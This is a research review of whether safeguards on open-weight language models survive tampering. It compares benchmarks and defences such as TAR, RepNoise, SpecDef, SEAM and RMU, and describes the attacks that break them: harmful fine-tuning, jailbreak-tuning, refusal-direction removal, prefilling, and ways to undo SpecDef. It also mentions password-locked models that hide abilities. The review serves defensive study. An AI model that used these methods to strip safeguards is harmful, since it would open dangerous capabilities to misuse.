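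The ability measurement is imprecise because it uses 140 questions. At an accuracy of 44%, the standard error is about 4 percentage points, so chance can decide whether a borderline trial passes. General ability may also be the wrong thing to measure for a particular threat. In 28 cases where MMLU-Pro scores fell by at least 10%, scores for mathematics, conversation, following instructions and one of the coding tests usually fell too. Scores on LAB-Bench, a test of biology research skills, showed no correlation with MMLU-Pro scores, so a tester worried about biological weapons would want to measure biology skills directly.

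### What TamperBench found

Every model reached a harm score of roughly 0.68 or more under at least one attack that stayed within the limit on lost ability. The table gives results for some of the larger models. The figures for Triplet are calculated from the differences that Hossain and colleagues report between Triplet and the undefended model.

| Model | Average harm score, malicious attacks | Harm score, worst attack |
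|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct with Triplet | 0.52 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.74 | 0.87 |

Hossain and colleagues call Triplet the leading defence based on its average score, but its worst-case score is almost the same as the undefended model's. The average matters if each attack method takes resources to try, since a defence that stops most methods makes the search longer. Such a defence gives little protection against an attacker who already knows which method works, and attackers can learn this from published benchmarks.

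TAR lowered the worst-case score by 0.21 but greatly reduced the model's general performance. Before any attack, the TAR model scored about 16% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 44% for the model it was built from. Part of the drop came from its failure to answer with a letter as instructed, but it still reached only 24% when a more forgiving judge graded the answers in a later round of tests. The 10% limit doesn't detect this loss because it compares each attacked model with the same model just before the attack.

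Jailbreak-tuning was usually the most harmful attack, even though only 2% of its training data was harmful. Its inventors had kept the share low to get past the filters of commercial fine-tuning services. An attacker who has the model's weights doesn't face those filters, so the benchmark's later version uses only harmful examples.

Harmful training with an adapter did at least as well as full fine-tuning on 14 of the 21 models, with a similar or smaller loss of ability. Cao and colleagues found full fine-tuning more damaging, but they trained on harmless data and did not search for the best settings, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. Training on harmless text also tended to raise harm scores in TamperBench.

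The further training that turns a base model into a chat model was associated with lower harm scores after tampering in Qwen3 but higher ones in Llama 3. After an attack, the Llama chat models refused about as often as the base models but gave better answers when they complied. Answer quality also affects comparisons between model sizes. After malicious attacks, the smallest Qwen3 base model had an average harm score of 0.76, compared with 0.84 for the 8-billion-parameter one, though their refusal rates were nearly equal. The smaller model scored lower mainly because its answers were worse, so its lower score is not evidence of a stronger safeguard.

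### Scoring the whole course of an attack

TamperBench measures the model after an attack ends, whereas *TamperTest* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026) measures it during the attack. The paper argues that a safeguard that holds for 400 steps is stronger than one that fails at step 50, even if both models end up in the same state. Dahlgren and Muhamed fine-tuned 11 models for 500 steps and tested them every 100 steps.

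Their test concerns knowledge rather than refusals. Safety at step *t* is the share of questions the model gets wrong on WMDP-bio, a multiple-choice test of biology knowledge related to weapons. Capability is the model's average accuracy on three general tests. The tamper resistance score is their product,

TRS(*t*) = Safety(*t*) × Capability(*t*),

and the tamper resistance integral is the area under the curve of TRS from the first step to the last. The published values lie between 0.145 and 0.358, which corresponds to the average height of the curve.

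Suppose two defended models both start with a safety of 0.75 and a capability of 0.60, for a TRS of 0.45. Both end with a safety of 0.40 and the same capability, for a TRS of 0.24. Model A's safety doesn't drop until step 400, while model B's has already dropped by step 100.

| Step | 0 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 | Average height |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRS of model A | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.429 |
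| TRS of model B | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.261 |

The average height is the mean height, over the five intervals, of the straight lines joining the points. For model A, it is (4 × 0.45 + 0.345) / 5, where 0.345 is the height at the midpoint of the last interval. The two models' average heights differ clearly, although their scores would be equal if only the end points were tested.

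The integral can also give very different models the same score. Suppose model C keeps a safety of 0.75 throughout but has a capability of only 0.348. Its TRS is always 0.261, so it ties with model B. An attacker can extract model B's dangerous knowledge within 100 steps, and the model stays useful. Model C never reveals any dangerous knowledge, but it performs poorly for everybody. Model A's high score is no assurance against an attacker who is willing to train for 500 steps. An attacker can also save checkpoints throughout training and keep the best one. Dahlgren and Muhamed found that models sometimes partly recovered during an attack, so the worst moment may matter more than the average.

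The TAR model came last, with a score of 0.145. Its average safety was 0.917, but its average capability was only 0.144. WMDP-bio questions have four options, so random guessing would get 25% right, for a safety of 0.75. The TAR model's safety of 0.917 means it did much worse than guessing, which suggests that it often failed to give a usable answer.

TamperBench disqualifies an attack that causes a large loss of the model's ability, which helps the defence, whereas TamperTest lowers the defence's score for the same loss. TamperBench's rule fits the threat better, since a thief has no use for a stolen model that loses its abilities under harmful training. SEAM is designed to cause this loss, so it would score lower on TamperTest for working as intended. However, Dahlgren and Muhamed include preserved capability in their definition of tamper resistance, and honest users who want to fine-tune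 a model on biology papers would also want its capability preserved.

Small differences in the integral mean little. Llama 3 with LAT scored 0.321 and undefended Llama 3.1 scored 0.316, but these are different base models. Halving the number of examples per step changed the undefended model's score by 0.022, more than four times the gap between the two models. Each test also used only 100 questions and a single learning rate. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, which has no special defence against tampering, scored highest.

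### Recovered knowledge or new knowledge

When a model answers dangerous questions correctly after an attack, the attack may have uncovered knowledge that was still in the weights or taught the model something new. The result is the same for the attacker, but an attacker who has to teach the model must find the knowledge first, so the model adds less to the danger.

Deeb and Roger (2024) point out in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* that counting the fine-tuning steps until the knowledge returns isn't enough without a baseline. If accuracy recovers after 200 steps, evaluators can't tell whether that is few or many without knowing how many steps a model would need to learn the same material from scratch.

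The baseline is a control model that never had the knowledge. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained a small model on English and Korean text and a control of the same design on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the control's outputs in both languages until the two were nearly indistinguishable, so it appeared to have forgotten Korean. But when they trained both models on Korean for up to 500 steps, the bilingual model learned it much faster than the control. They tried several learning rates and compared the fastest recovery at each point, so a badly chosen rate could not explain the gap. A model that started from random weights and was trained to copy the control learned Korean at about the same pace as the control.

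A model can also relearn more slowly than the control. *UNO (2025)*, a study of image generators, reports this for a dataset of handwritten digits, but on a dataset of faces every model recovered more than the control. Slow relearning doesn't necessarily mean the knowledge is gone, because some defences aim to make training itself harder. Deeb and Roger note that counting training steps is a poor way to test these defences.

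Training a control from scratch is affordable for small models. O'Brien and colleagues trained models of the same design, each with 6.9 billion weights, on filtered and unfiltered text, and released them. For a leading commercial model, training a control would mean paying for most of the original training again.

Deeb and Roger's own method avoids this problem. They take unrelated facts, such as the years of different historical events, and apply unlearning to all of them. They then retrain the model on four-fifths of the facts and test it on the rest. Learning when one event took place doesn't help the model guess the date of another, so correct answers about the remaining facts must come from knowledge that was still in the weights. To check that the facts are unrelated, a tester can take a model that never saw any of them, train it on the same four-fifths, and confirm that its score on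 the rest doesn't rise.

They calculate a recovery rate by dividing the retrained model's accuracy on the remaining facts by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. If the two score 60% and 65%, the recovery rate is 92%. The methods they tested left at least 88% of knowledge from the original training recoverable. On four-option questions, a model that had lost everything would still get about 25% right by guessing, so its recovery rate would be about 38% if the original model scored 65%.

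The method works for separate facts but less well for skills. To use WMDP, Deeb and Roger had to remove questions that tested skills and questions that relied on the same information as each other.

An attack may also teach a model shortcuts for multiple-choice tests, and a tester who uses only that format might mistake the higher score for recovered knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% on the public WMDP biology questions. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model never sees the options side by side. An attack on activations raised their filtered models' scores on the multiple-choice questions but not on this version, and they suspect that the models had learned such shortcuts.

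### Steps, dollars and effort

Researchers often measure resistance in fine-tuning steps. This is convenient for comparing defences on one model with the same settings, but unreliable across studies because the amount of text in a step can vary. Each step in O'Brien and colleagues' attack processed up to about twice as much text as a step in TamperTest.

Casper and colleagues raise a more basic objection. Running thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, so a model that resists them may still not be secure. The 10,000-step attack on the filtered models took longer, about 34 processor-hours, which would cost about $100 at $3 an hour. It used about 1/1,800 as many tokens as the model's original training, so by this measure even record resistance forces an attacker to repeat only a tiny fraction of the developer's work.

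The price of an attack rises roughly in proportion to the number of weights in the model. The same attack on a model a hundred times larger would cost around $10,000, which would deter a hobbyist but not a criminal group or a state. Undefended models are far cheaper to attack. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM) (2026)* cites an early experiment that removed the safety training from the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model for under $200.

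The cost of one successful run leaves out the failed runs before it. If a defence is so sensitive to settings that an attacker needs 40 trials, an attack that costs $100 per run costs $4,000 in total. The attacker also needs data and someone competent to run the training. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much the need for data would hinder attackers. That need would hardly matter to an attacker who only wants to remove refusals and uses reinforcement learning.

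Computing operations are a more stable unit than dollars because they don't depend on rental prices. *Risk Under Pressure (2026)* uses them to measure prompt-based attacks, and reports that the number of operations needed to break a single model differed by a factor of up to about five between categories of harm. A single figure for a whole model can therefore overstate the computation needed to break it in the worst category. Operations also leave out people's time, so a useful result would state the steps, tokens, operations, number of failed trials and testers' skills.

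### What a passed test proves

One successful attack shows that a safeguard can be broken, but a failed attack shows only that the safeguard withstood that attack with those settings and that budget. SEAM and TAR were built to resist fine-tuning, so a tester who tried only fine-tuning might pass them. On one set of harmful requests to an 8-billion-parameter model, removing refusal directions, which involves no fine-tuning, raised the share answered from 2% to 73% for SEAM and from 5% to 26% for TAR.

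Attackers can also combine methods. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models held up well against fine-tuning alone, and adding Circuit Breaking made them less able to use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. None of the defended models withstood fine-tuning combined with a prompt that contained the relevant text.

A tester can check whether an attack is strong enough to recover a hidden ability by trying it on a model known to have one. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models (2024)* describes models trained to show certain abilities only when the prompt contains a password. Fine-tuning on a few good examples was often enough to bring out the hidden ability without the password. If an attack fails on such a model, its failure on a defended model is little evidence that the defense works.

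The result also depends on who runs the test, because people who design a defence tend to test it against the attacks they had in mind when they built it. According to Casper and colleagues, developers often report that their models resist thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples, but the best result other researchers have confirmed with their own attacks is resistance to several hundred training steps. Some of the difference may arise because one figure counts examples and the other counts steps, but later attacks by other researchers, including Qi and colleagues, have overturned published claims of resistance.

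## Whether refusal training and fine-tuning defences survive attack

Ordinary refusal training gives almost no protection against someone who can change a model's weights. Fine-tuning on ten examples was enough to break GPT-3.5's refusals, and newer models such as gpt-oss have been no more resistant.

The number of steps an attack takes depends heavily on the learning rate. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, trained Llama-3.1-8B on harmful answers at five learning rates and counted the steps until its harmfulness score passed 60%. This took 40 steps at the highest rate and 293 at the lowest, which is still little compute. A much smaller model, with 360 million weights, passed 70% within 10 steps.

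Researchers have therefore tried to build stronger defences into the weights before release. Some train the model against simulated attacks, and some scramble its internal response to harmful text. Others make any further training very slow, or set the model up so that harmful training ruins it.

### Training against simulated attacks

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025) developed the best-known of these defences, TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. The developer first gives the model an ordinary safeguard, which doesn't itself have to resist tampering. To restrict knowledge related to weapons, for instance, the researchers trained the model so that dangerous text produced activations close to random vectors. A program then repeatedly simulates a fine-tuning attack on the model and adjusts the weights it had before the attack so that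 the same attack would work less well.

Written as an objective, the second stage looks for the weights *θ* that minimise

*λ*₁ × average of *L*_TR(attack(*θ*)) + *λ*₂ × *L*_retain(*θ*).

Here attack(*θ*) means the weights after a simulated attack, and the average is over attacks that use different data. *L*_TR is large when the attack has succeeded. *L*_retain is large when the model predicts ordinary text badly or when its activations on that text have drifted from their original values. The two multipliers set how much each loss counts.

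Calculating the exact gradient of the first part would take a great deal of computation, because the program would have to trace how each original weight influences every step of the attack. Tamirisa and colleagues instead calculate the gradient at the attacked weights and apply it to the original ones.

The effect can be seen in a model with a single weight *w* that refuses with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*w*)). Suppose *w* is 1, so the model refuses 73% of the time, and a simulated attack lowers *w* by 2. At −1, the chance of refusal is 27%, and the slope of the refusal loss is 0.27 − 1, or −0.73. With a step size of 0.5, the program adds about 0.37 to the original weight, making it 1.37, and then simulates another attack from there. Once *w* reaches about 4.9, the model still refuses 95% of the time after losing 2. But an attacker who trains for longer and lowers *w* by 6 reduces the chance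 of refusal to about 26%.

The choice of *L*_TR mattered a great deal. An earlier method tried to make the attacker's loss as large as possible. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the loss rose sharply in the first few steps of the attack but was soon low again. For weapons knowledge, they instead rewarded high entropy, so that the model would spread its predictions evenly over the possible next tokens after the attack. This eventually held back the simulated attacker for all 64 steps.

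The researchers then tried 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long, on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights. After the attacks, the TAR model answered 35% of WMDP's biology questions correctly on average, compared with 70.5% for the undefended model and 25% for guessing. Its chemistry and cybersecurity results were even closer to guessing.

Despite this average, eight of the 26 attacks raised the biology score above 40%, and the strongest raised it to 68%, nearly the undefended level. TAR resisted some methods unevenly, including training an adapter. The defence also reduced the model's general knowledge, lowering its score on the other subjects of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, from 67% to 55%.

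TAR did much less to protect refusals, the more common safeguard. After five fine-tuning attacks, harmful requests succeeded 63.9% of the time on average, against 72.5% for the ordinary refusal-trained model. A difference of about nine percentage points seems unlikely to deter an attacker. TAR also lowered the score on a test of conversational ability from 8.1 to 6.3.

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) also reduced their claim. They reported resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps in the first version of their paper, but refer to hundreds of steps in the published version.

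### Small changes that broke two defences

Representation noising, or RepNoise, trains a model so that harmful questions and answers push its activations at every layer towards random noise. This is meant to leave little harmful information for later training to build on. RepNoise's developers reported that their model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples, but acknowledged that a high learning rate could defeat the defence.

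Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tested the released RepNoise and TAR models. They used only the kinds of attack that each defence was supposed to withstand, and started with minimal changes to the original evaluations.

Researchers tested RepNoise by rerunning the original attack with the same code and settings but shuffling the training examples. The original code always used the same order, so every run gave the same result. With five random orders, the results varied widely. At two of the three learning rates, the worst run left the RepNoise model almost as harmful as an undefended Llama 2 model after the same attack. An attacker could beat the defence by repeating the attack a few times with the examples in different orders.

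TAR failed in the same way. Its developers had reported that two attacks failed completely and that a third raised the biology score only to about 45%. Qi and colleagues repeated each attack five times, and the best run of each raised the score above 60%.

They then made other changes:

- They replaced each defence's own training code with a widely used public library. The attacks became more reliable, and the RepNoise model ended up as vulnerable as the undefended one.
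- They increased the learning rate more gradually at the start of the attack on TAR and lowered it later. The attack then worked consistently.
- They trained the TAR model on harmless biology text that its developers had meant it to keep. This also recovered much of the restricted knowledge.
- They put the test questions to an early TAR model in Llama 3's normal chat format and read its full answers. Its score rose from about 25% to over 45% without any attack on the weights.

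In the original attacks, the gradients were enormous during the first few steps, which probably caused updates large enough to damage the model. The second change, starting with smaller steps, avoided this damage, and training then went smoothly. This shows that the released TAR model's resistance depended considerably on the start of the attack, even though Tamirisa and colleagues had chosen their entropy loss partly to avoid a defence that acted only then.

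TAR's developers traced the problem with the chat format to biology text that had got into the data meant to preserve ordinary abilities, and they released a corrected model. The corrected model no longer gave the answers, but it often produced nonsense when asked harmless questions such as what microbiology is. It scored 4.8% on school mathematics problems, compared with 74.4% for the original Llama 3 model. It also complied with more harmful requests of other kinds (18.8% of one set, up from 4.3%), perhaps because the new training had weakened the original refusals.

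Qi and colleagues do not conclude that such defences are worthless. They compare them to household safes, some of which are rated to keep out an expert with common burglary tools for more than 15 minutes. Developers could make a similarly narrow claim about a defence if they named the attacker's tools and searched thoroughly among the attacks those tools allow.

Later tests suggest that TAR does slow an attacker down. Domenic Rosati, who led the work on RepNoise, retested both defences in 2026 with the colleagues named above. They fine-tuned defended versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on biology text and measured how many steps it took for the models to answer 60% of WMDP's biology questions correctly. At the lowest learning rate, neither defended model reached 60% within 510 steps. At the other four rates, the RepNoise model took 30 to 40 steps and the TAR model took 66 to 126. An undefended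 model took 10 to 30, though it started from a higher score.

### Slowing the attacker's training

Rosati and colleagues tried to cause this delay deliberately, with a method called spectral deformation (SpecDef). It relies on the fact that gradient descent needs smaller steps when the loss curves more sharply around the current weights, because a large step overshoots and increases the loss. If a developer could make the loss curve extremely sharply without changing what the model does, an attacker would have to use steps too small to accomplish anything.

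Suppose a tiny part of a model multiplies its input by *a* and then by *b*, where both equal 1. Changing *a* to 10,000 and *b* to 0.0001 leaves the output the same. But for an input of 1, adding 0.01 to *b* now raises the output from 1 to 101, instead of to 1.01. If the loss is half the squared error, its curvature with respect to *b* is *a*², which has risen from 1 to 100 million. Plain gradient descent becomes unstable when the step size exceeds 2 divided by the curvature, so the limit falls from 2 to 0.00000002. Steps that small would hardly move the model's other weights.

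SpecDef does this to whole matrices. A matrix stretches its inputs by different amounts in different directions, and these amounts are its singular values. SpecDef picks a few layers, multiplies the largest singular values of a matrix in each by a large number, and inserts a new matrix next to it that cancels the change. This takes less than 15 seconds for ten layers of gpt-oss-20b. Even with a multiplier of one billion, scores on general tests changed by at most about one percentage point.

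In the experiments, altering five layers was usually enough. With a multiplier of 10,000, attempts to restore biology knowledge to Llama-3.1-8B ruined the model within about 10 to 13 steps at every learning rate tested. Rosati and colleagues count this as a success for the defence because it leaves the attacker with a useless model. Three training methods that take the shape of the loss into account did not defeat the defence when the multiplier was large enough.

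A multiplier that is too small can help the attacker. In one set of harmful fine-tuning runs at the lowest learning rate, a multiplier of 1,000 cut the average length of a run from 293 steps to 33. At least one of the three runs ruined the model, but the average harmfulness score at the end was 67%. The defence also blocks harmless fine-tuning, because it makes training on any data difficult. This is a serious drawback for developers who publish weights for others to adapt.

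An attacker who understands SpecDef can undo it. In the tiny example, the attacker only has to replace *a* and *b* with their product, and adjacent matrices can be combined in the same way. A developer might be able to disguise the change, but Rosati and colleagues prove that a more general attack would still work. The attacker splits each altered matrix into *k* consecutive matrices, each with a largest singular value equal to the *k*th root of the original's. For example, splitting a matrix whose largest singular value is 1,000,000 into three gives matrices whose largest singular value is 100.

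Attackers can overcome this defence by adding layers, which makes the model larger. When Rosati and colleagues altered a single layer with a multiplier of 1,000,000, adding two layers made the attack work again after about 100 steps. When they altered nearly all of a small model, the attacker had to make it about six times as large. With a multiplier ten times higher, the attacker had to make the model about ten times as large, which raised the time per training step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. This might stop a hobbyist with one graphics card, but hardly anyone with a substantial budget.

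### How far the theoretical limit reaches

The proof covers only defences that slow training by increasing the curvature of the loss. Under standard assumptions about the data and the network's other components, a defender can increase the curvature without limit while preserving the model's behaviour only by changing the weight matrices. An attacker can reverse any such change, and the resources needed grow in proportion to the number of added layers.

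Rosati and colleagues sometimes state the result more broadly, as a limit on any method that works by lengthening the attacker's training. They also consider lengthening it by starting the attacker in a region from which training can't escape, or far from any harmful solution. But they set these options aside mainly because of earlier research, so the two theorems alone don't rule them out. The theorems also don't cover a model that never learned the dangerous material, or one that an attacker can train easily but only by destroying its usefulness.

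There is no proof that every defence can be undone with little fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues concede that enough fine-tuning will undo any safeguard, but this leaves open how much is enough. At the extreme, the attacker would have to repeat the developer's original training, and a defence that forced this would be about as good as not releasing the model.

### Models built to break under attack

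Self-destructing models are meant to work in this second way. SEAM, the most prominent example, uses two gradients, which are the directions of weight change that would make harmful answers more likely and that would improve ordinary answers. Its training adds a loss equal to the cosine of the angle between them, which is lowest, at −1, when they point in opposite directions.

Suppose a model has two weights, and the gradient of the harmful loss is (3, 4) while the gradient of the ordinary loss is (−3, −4). An attacker who minimises the harmful loss with a step size of 0.01 changes the weights by (−0.03, −0.04). This lowers the harmful loss by about 0.25 and raises the ordinary loss by the same amount, so the step that makes the model more willing to give harmful answers also makes it less capable. SEAM also trains the model to refuse and to assign a low probability to harmful answers.

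Other methods also try to make harmful fine-tuning damage the model's general abilities. CTRAP simulates one harmful training step and trains the resulting model to answer ordinary messages with a fixed error token. SDD teaches the model to answer harmful questions with fluent but irrelevant text, on the theory that an attacker who trains this away will also damage the model's ability to follow instructions.

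All of these traps depend on the attacker using gradients, but removing refusal directions doesn't require them. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* reports that this attack beat SEAM on three test sets, with success rates of 73%, 96% and 93% counting all 96 versions of the edit. The attack did not trigger SEAM's trap, and after a single version of the edit, the model's MMLU score was 61.5%, compared with 63% before.

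TAR held up better in this experiment, with success rates of 26%, 62% and 33% on the same three sets. But the TAR model scored only 47% on MMLU before the attack, compared with 68% for the undefended model.

The paper also proposes a defence, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which applies TAR's basic idea to abliteration. During training, ART removes a refusal direction from the model and then adjusts the weights so that the edited model is less likely to give harmful answers. A separate experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct compared ART with earlier defences, including Vaccine, which trains the model to keep refusing while its activations are disturbed.

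| Defence | Harmful answers after fine-tuning | Harmful answers after removing refusal directions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 99% |
| RepNoise | 75.8% | 87% |
| Vaccine | 56.8% | 79% |
| SEAM | 73.4% | 98% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65% |
| TAR and ART | 43.0% | 67% |

ART reduced the success of the attack it was trained on but had no effect on fine-tuning. Combining it with TAR helped against both, but an attacker could still get harmful answers to at least 40% of requests by either route. The attack success rate for SEAM after fine-tuning should be interpreted cautiously, because it doesn't measure whether the attacked model was still useful. Removing refusal directions from TAR succeeded on 83% of requests here but 26% in the first experiment, which used requests from the same source. TAR's apparent strength against this attack in the first experiment may therefore have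 depended on how that copy was trained or tested.

*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) extends the point to attacks that require no training. It covers three models: Qwen3.5-9B, a small model called SafeLM whose developers built safety into its initial training, and a Llama model with 1 billion weights and a self-destructing safeguard. One type of attack combined a malicious system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message) with prefilling, in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer. The other type removed refusals from the models' internal representations. The attacks substantially increased harmful answers. The paper recommends testing a model before release against changes to its prompts, representations and weights.

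### What happens when the attacker keeps going

An attacker who chooses fine-tuning can also train for longer. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) examined 15 defences and found that all were designed to resist only limited attacks, such as a small change to the weights or a short simulated attack. SEAM, for instance, makes gradients oppose each other at and around the released weights, but nothing keeps them opposed once training has moved the model elsewhere. The developer has to settle on a defence before release, so the attacker can examine the result before deciding how long to train.

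Zloczower and colleagues tested six of the 15 defences, including Vaccine, CTRAP and SDD, on four chat models with 7 to 8 billion weights. The attack trained an adapter on 9,000 harmful questions and answers in three passes, totalling 3,375 steps. They repeated it at three learning rates, which made 72 runs on defended models. At 21 points in each run, they measured the model's general ability and used the StrongREJECT judge to score its harmfulness.

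Harmfulness increased in all 72 runs, by an average of 0.372. An increase alone is weak evidence against a defence, since the smallest was only 0.022 and a defence that delays an attack may still be worth having. The comparison with undefended models is stronger evidence. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished with harmfulness between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended model. In most runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the data, as it did in the undefended model, so many of the defences did not delay the attack much either.

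Some attacks reduced the model's general ability. On Zephyr with the CTRAP defence, the attack raised the harmfulness score from 0.028 to 0.521 and lowered the average score on four general tests from 57% to 50%, a real loss but probably not enough to make the model useless. Llama 2 with the Vaccine defence improved in general ability during the attack.

One defence, VAA, held up on one model, Zephyr. VAA puts extra emphasis on the safety examples a model is most likely to forget, and it kept Zephyr's harmfulness below 0.07 throughout. But the defended Zephyr was much weaker to begin with, scoring 43% on the general tests against 66% for the undefended model. On Qwen3-8B with the same defence, harmfulness reached 0.363 and general ability fell from 46% to 26%.

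Each run used only one random seed, and all runs used the same harmful dataset. Zloczower and colleagues did not test TAR, RepNoise or SEAM. They also note that three passes through 9,000 examples is a limited amount of training, so VAA might fail on Zephyr too with longer training.

### The defenders' reply

If defences fail because their simulated attacks are too short, developers could simulate longer ones. This takes a lot of compute with TAR, which runs a new attack for every adjustment to the model. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) presents PATCHER, a method that needs less compute. It runs one long simulated attack and records how much each weight changed. This list of changes, *δ*, is the attack vector. In the one-weight example above, *δ* would be −2.

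PATCHER then reuses the same vector for many adjustments. At each one, it tries to lower

*α* × *L*(*θ* + *δ*) + (1 − *α*) × *L*(*θ*),

where *L* measures how badly the model produces safe answers. The first part asks for safe answers after the attack and the second for safe answers before it. In the main experiments *α* was 0.5, each simulated attack lasted 300 steps, and the program used each vector for 1,000 adjustments before calculating a new one. It repeated this 15 times. Training took 2.25 hours, compared with 1 hour for ordinary refusal training and 2.5 for TAR. A version that runs attack and defence side by side took 1.55 hours but needed about twice as much memory.

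The paper gives a mathematical reason to prefer longer simulations. The defender's gradient only estimates the one that would best counter the real attack, and the upper limit on its error includes a term proportional to how many more steps the real attack takes than the simulated one. Reusing the vector adds a much smaller error when the learning rate is low. These results assume that the attacker uses the same data and learning rate as the simulation, which no defender can count on. They also limit only the error in a single adjustment, not how harmful the model is after an attack.

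The experiments mainly used a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights. The standard attack trained all of the model's weights for 2,000 steps on 200 harmful examples mixed with 800 mathematics problems. The table shows how often the attacked models gave harmful answers to requests from one test set, by the source of the attacker's harmful examples.

| Source of harmful examples | Ordinary refusal training | TAR | PATCHER |
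|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 56.0% | 91.2% | 18.2% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 70.4% | 92.1% | 37.1% |
| ToxicDPO | 76.1% | 97.0% | 71.4% |

The headline 67.5% reduction is the fall from 56.0% to 18.2% in the first row. That attack used BeaverTails, as did PATCHER's simulated attacks, although with different examples. The benefit was smaller with PKU-SafeRLHF, and with ToxicDPO it nearly disappeared on this test set. An attacker can choose any data, so the last row is a better guide to what a determined attacker could do.

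TAR does much worse here than ordinary refusal training, which conflicts with the earlier comparison on Llama-3.1. PATCHER's developers trained their own TAR model on a different, smaller base model, and TAR is sensitive to such details. TAR's poor results here may therefore reflect how hard it is to reproduce as much as how well it works.

The defence was weak with 50 simulated steps, improved quickly up to 300, and improved more slowly after that. PATCHER also made the model harder to trick with prompts alone. Its protection against fine-tuning weakened as the attacker's dataset grew, possibly because more varied data pushes the weights in directions that the simulations did not cover. The standard attack used only 200 harmful examples, compared with the 9,000 that Zloczower and colleagues used in their study, which did not examine PATCHER.

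## Whether unlearning, model editing and data filtering survive attack

A model trained to refuse dangerous requests still has the dangerous knowledge in its weights, so an attacker who removes the refusals gains access to it. Developers have therefore also tried to remove the knowledge from a finished model, overwrite it, or prevent the model from learning it.

Deeb and Roger count a fact as removed if nobody could infer anything about it from the model's weights after unlearning. For example, two imagined worlds might differ only in whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949, a date nobody could guess. In each world, a developer trains the same model on that world's text and then applies the same unlearning method. If the method removes the fact, the two final sets of weights differ only through the randomness of training, and nobody could tell from them which world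 they came from. In mathematical terms, *I*(*U*(*θ*); *Y*) = 0, where *Y* is the answer, *θ* the trained weights, *U* the unlearning method and *I* the mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

A model passes this test only if its weights do not store the date. A model trained to refuse the question or to answer it with nonsense fails, because its weights still store the date.

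Nobody can calculate mutual information for billions of weights, so researchers attack the model to test whether it still holds the removed knowledge. If an attack recovers an answer without supplying it, the weights still contained that answer.

### How RMU scrambles dangerous knowledge

Researchers attack RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) more often than any other unlearning method. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced both RMU and the 4,157 WMDP questions, which cover biology, chemistry and cybersecurity and cost over $200,000 to produce.

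RMU needs a "forget set" of texts on the dangerous subject and a "retain set" of ordinary texts. Before training, a program draws a random vector **u** of length one, with as many entries as the model's activations at a chosen layer, and multiplies it by a fixed number *c*. It then repeats three steps:

1. It runs a forget text through the model and measures how far the activations at the chosen layer are from *c***u**.
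2. It runs a retain text through both the model and a frozen copy of the original, and measures how far apart their activations are.
3. It adjusts the weights of a few lower layers to reduce a weighted sum of the two distances.

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, write the loss as

*L* = average over forget tokens of ‖*M*_θ(*t*) − *c***u**‖² + *α* × average over retain tokens of ‖*M*_θ(*t*) − *M*_ref(*t*)‖².

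*M*_θ(*t*) stands for the model's activations at token *t*, and *M*_ref(*t*) for the original model's. *α* sets how strongly the program protects the model's behavior on ordinary text.

Suppose the activations are two numbers, **u** is (0.6, 0.8) and *c* is 10, so the target is (6, 8). A forget token with activations (1, 2) has a squared distance from the target of 25 + 36, or 61. One training step moves it to (3, 4), which cuts the squared distance to 25. The same step moves a retain token from (2, 1) to (2.5, 1), a squared distance of 0.25. If *α* is 100, the retain part of the loss is 25, and the total falls from 61 to 50. If the retain token had moved twice as far, the retain part would have been 100 and the total would have risen.

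After RMU training, the upper layers receive something close to a random vector whenever the text concerns the dangerous subject. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2024) shows mathematically that this lowers the model's confidence in its next token, which leads to wrong or nonsensical answers. Łucki and colleagues observed that the method is very sensitive to keywords, and once one appears, the distortion affects every later token in the prompt. RMU deprives the upper layers of usable input, but nothing in its loss makes them lose what they learned.

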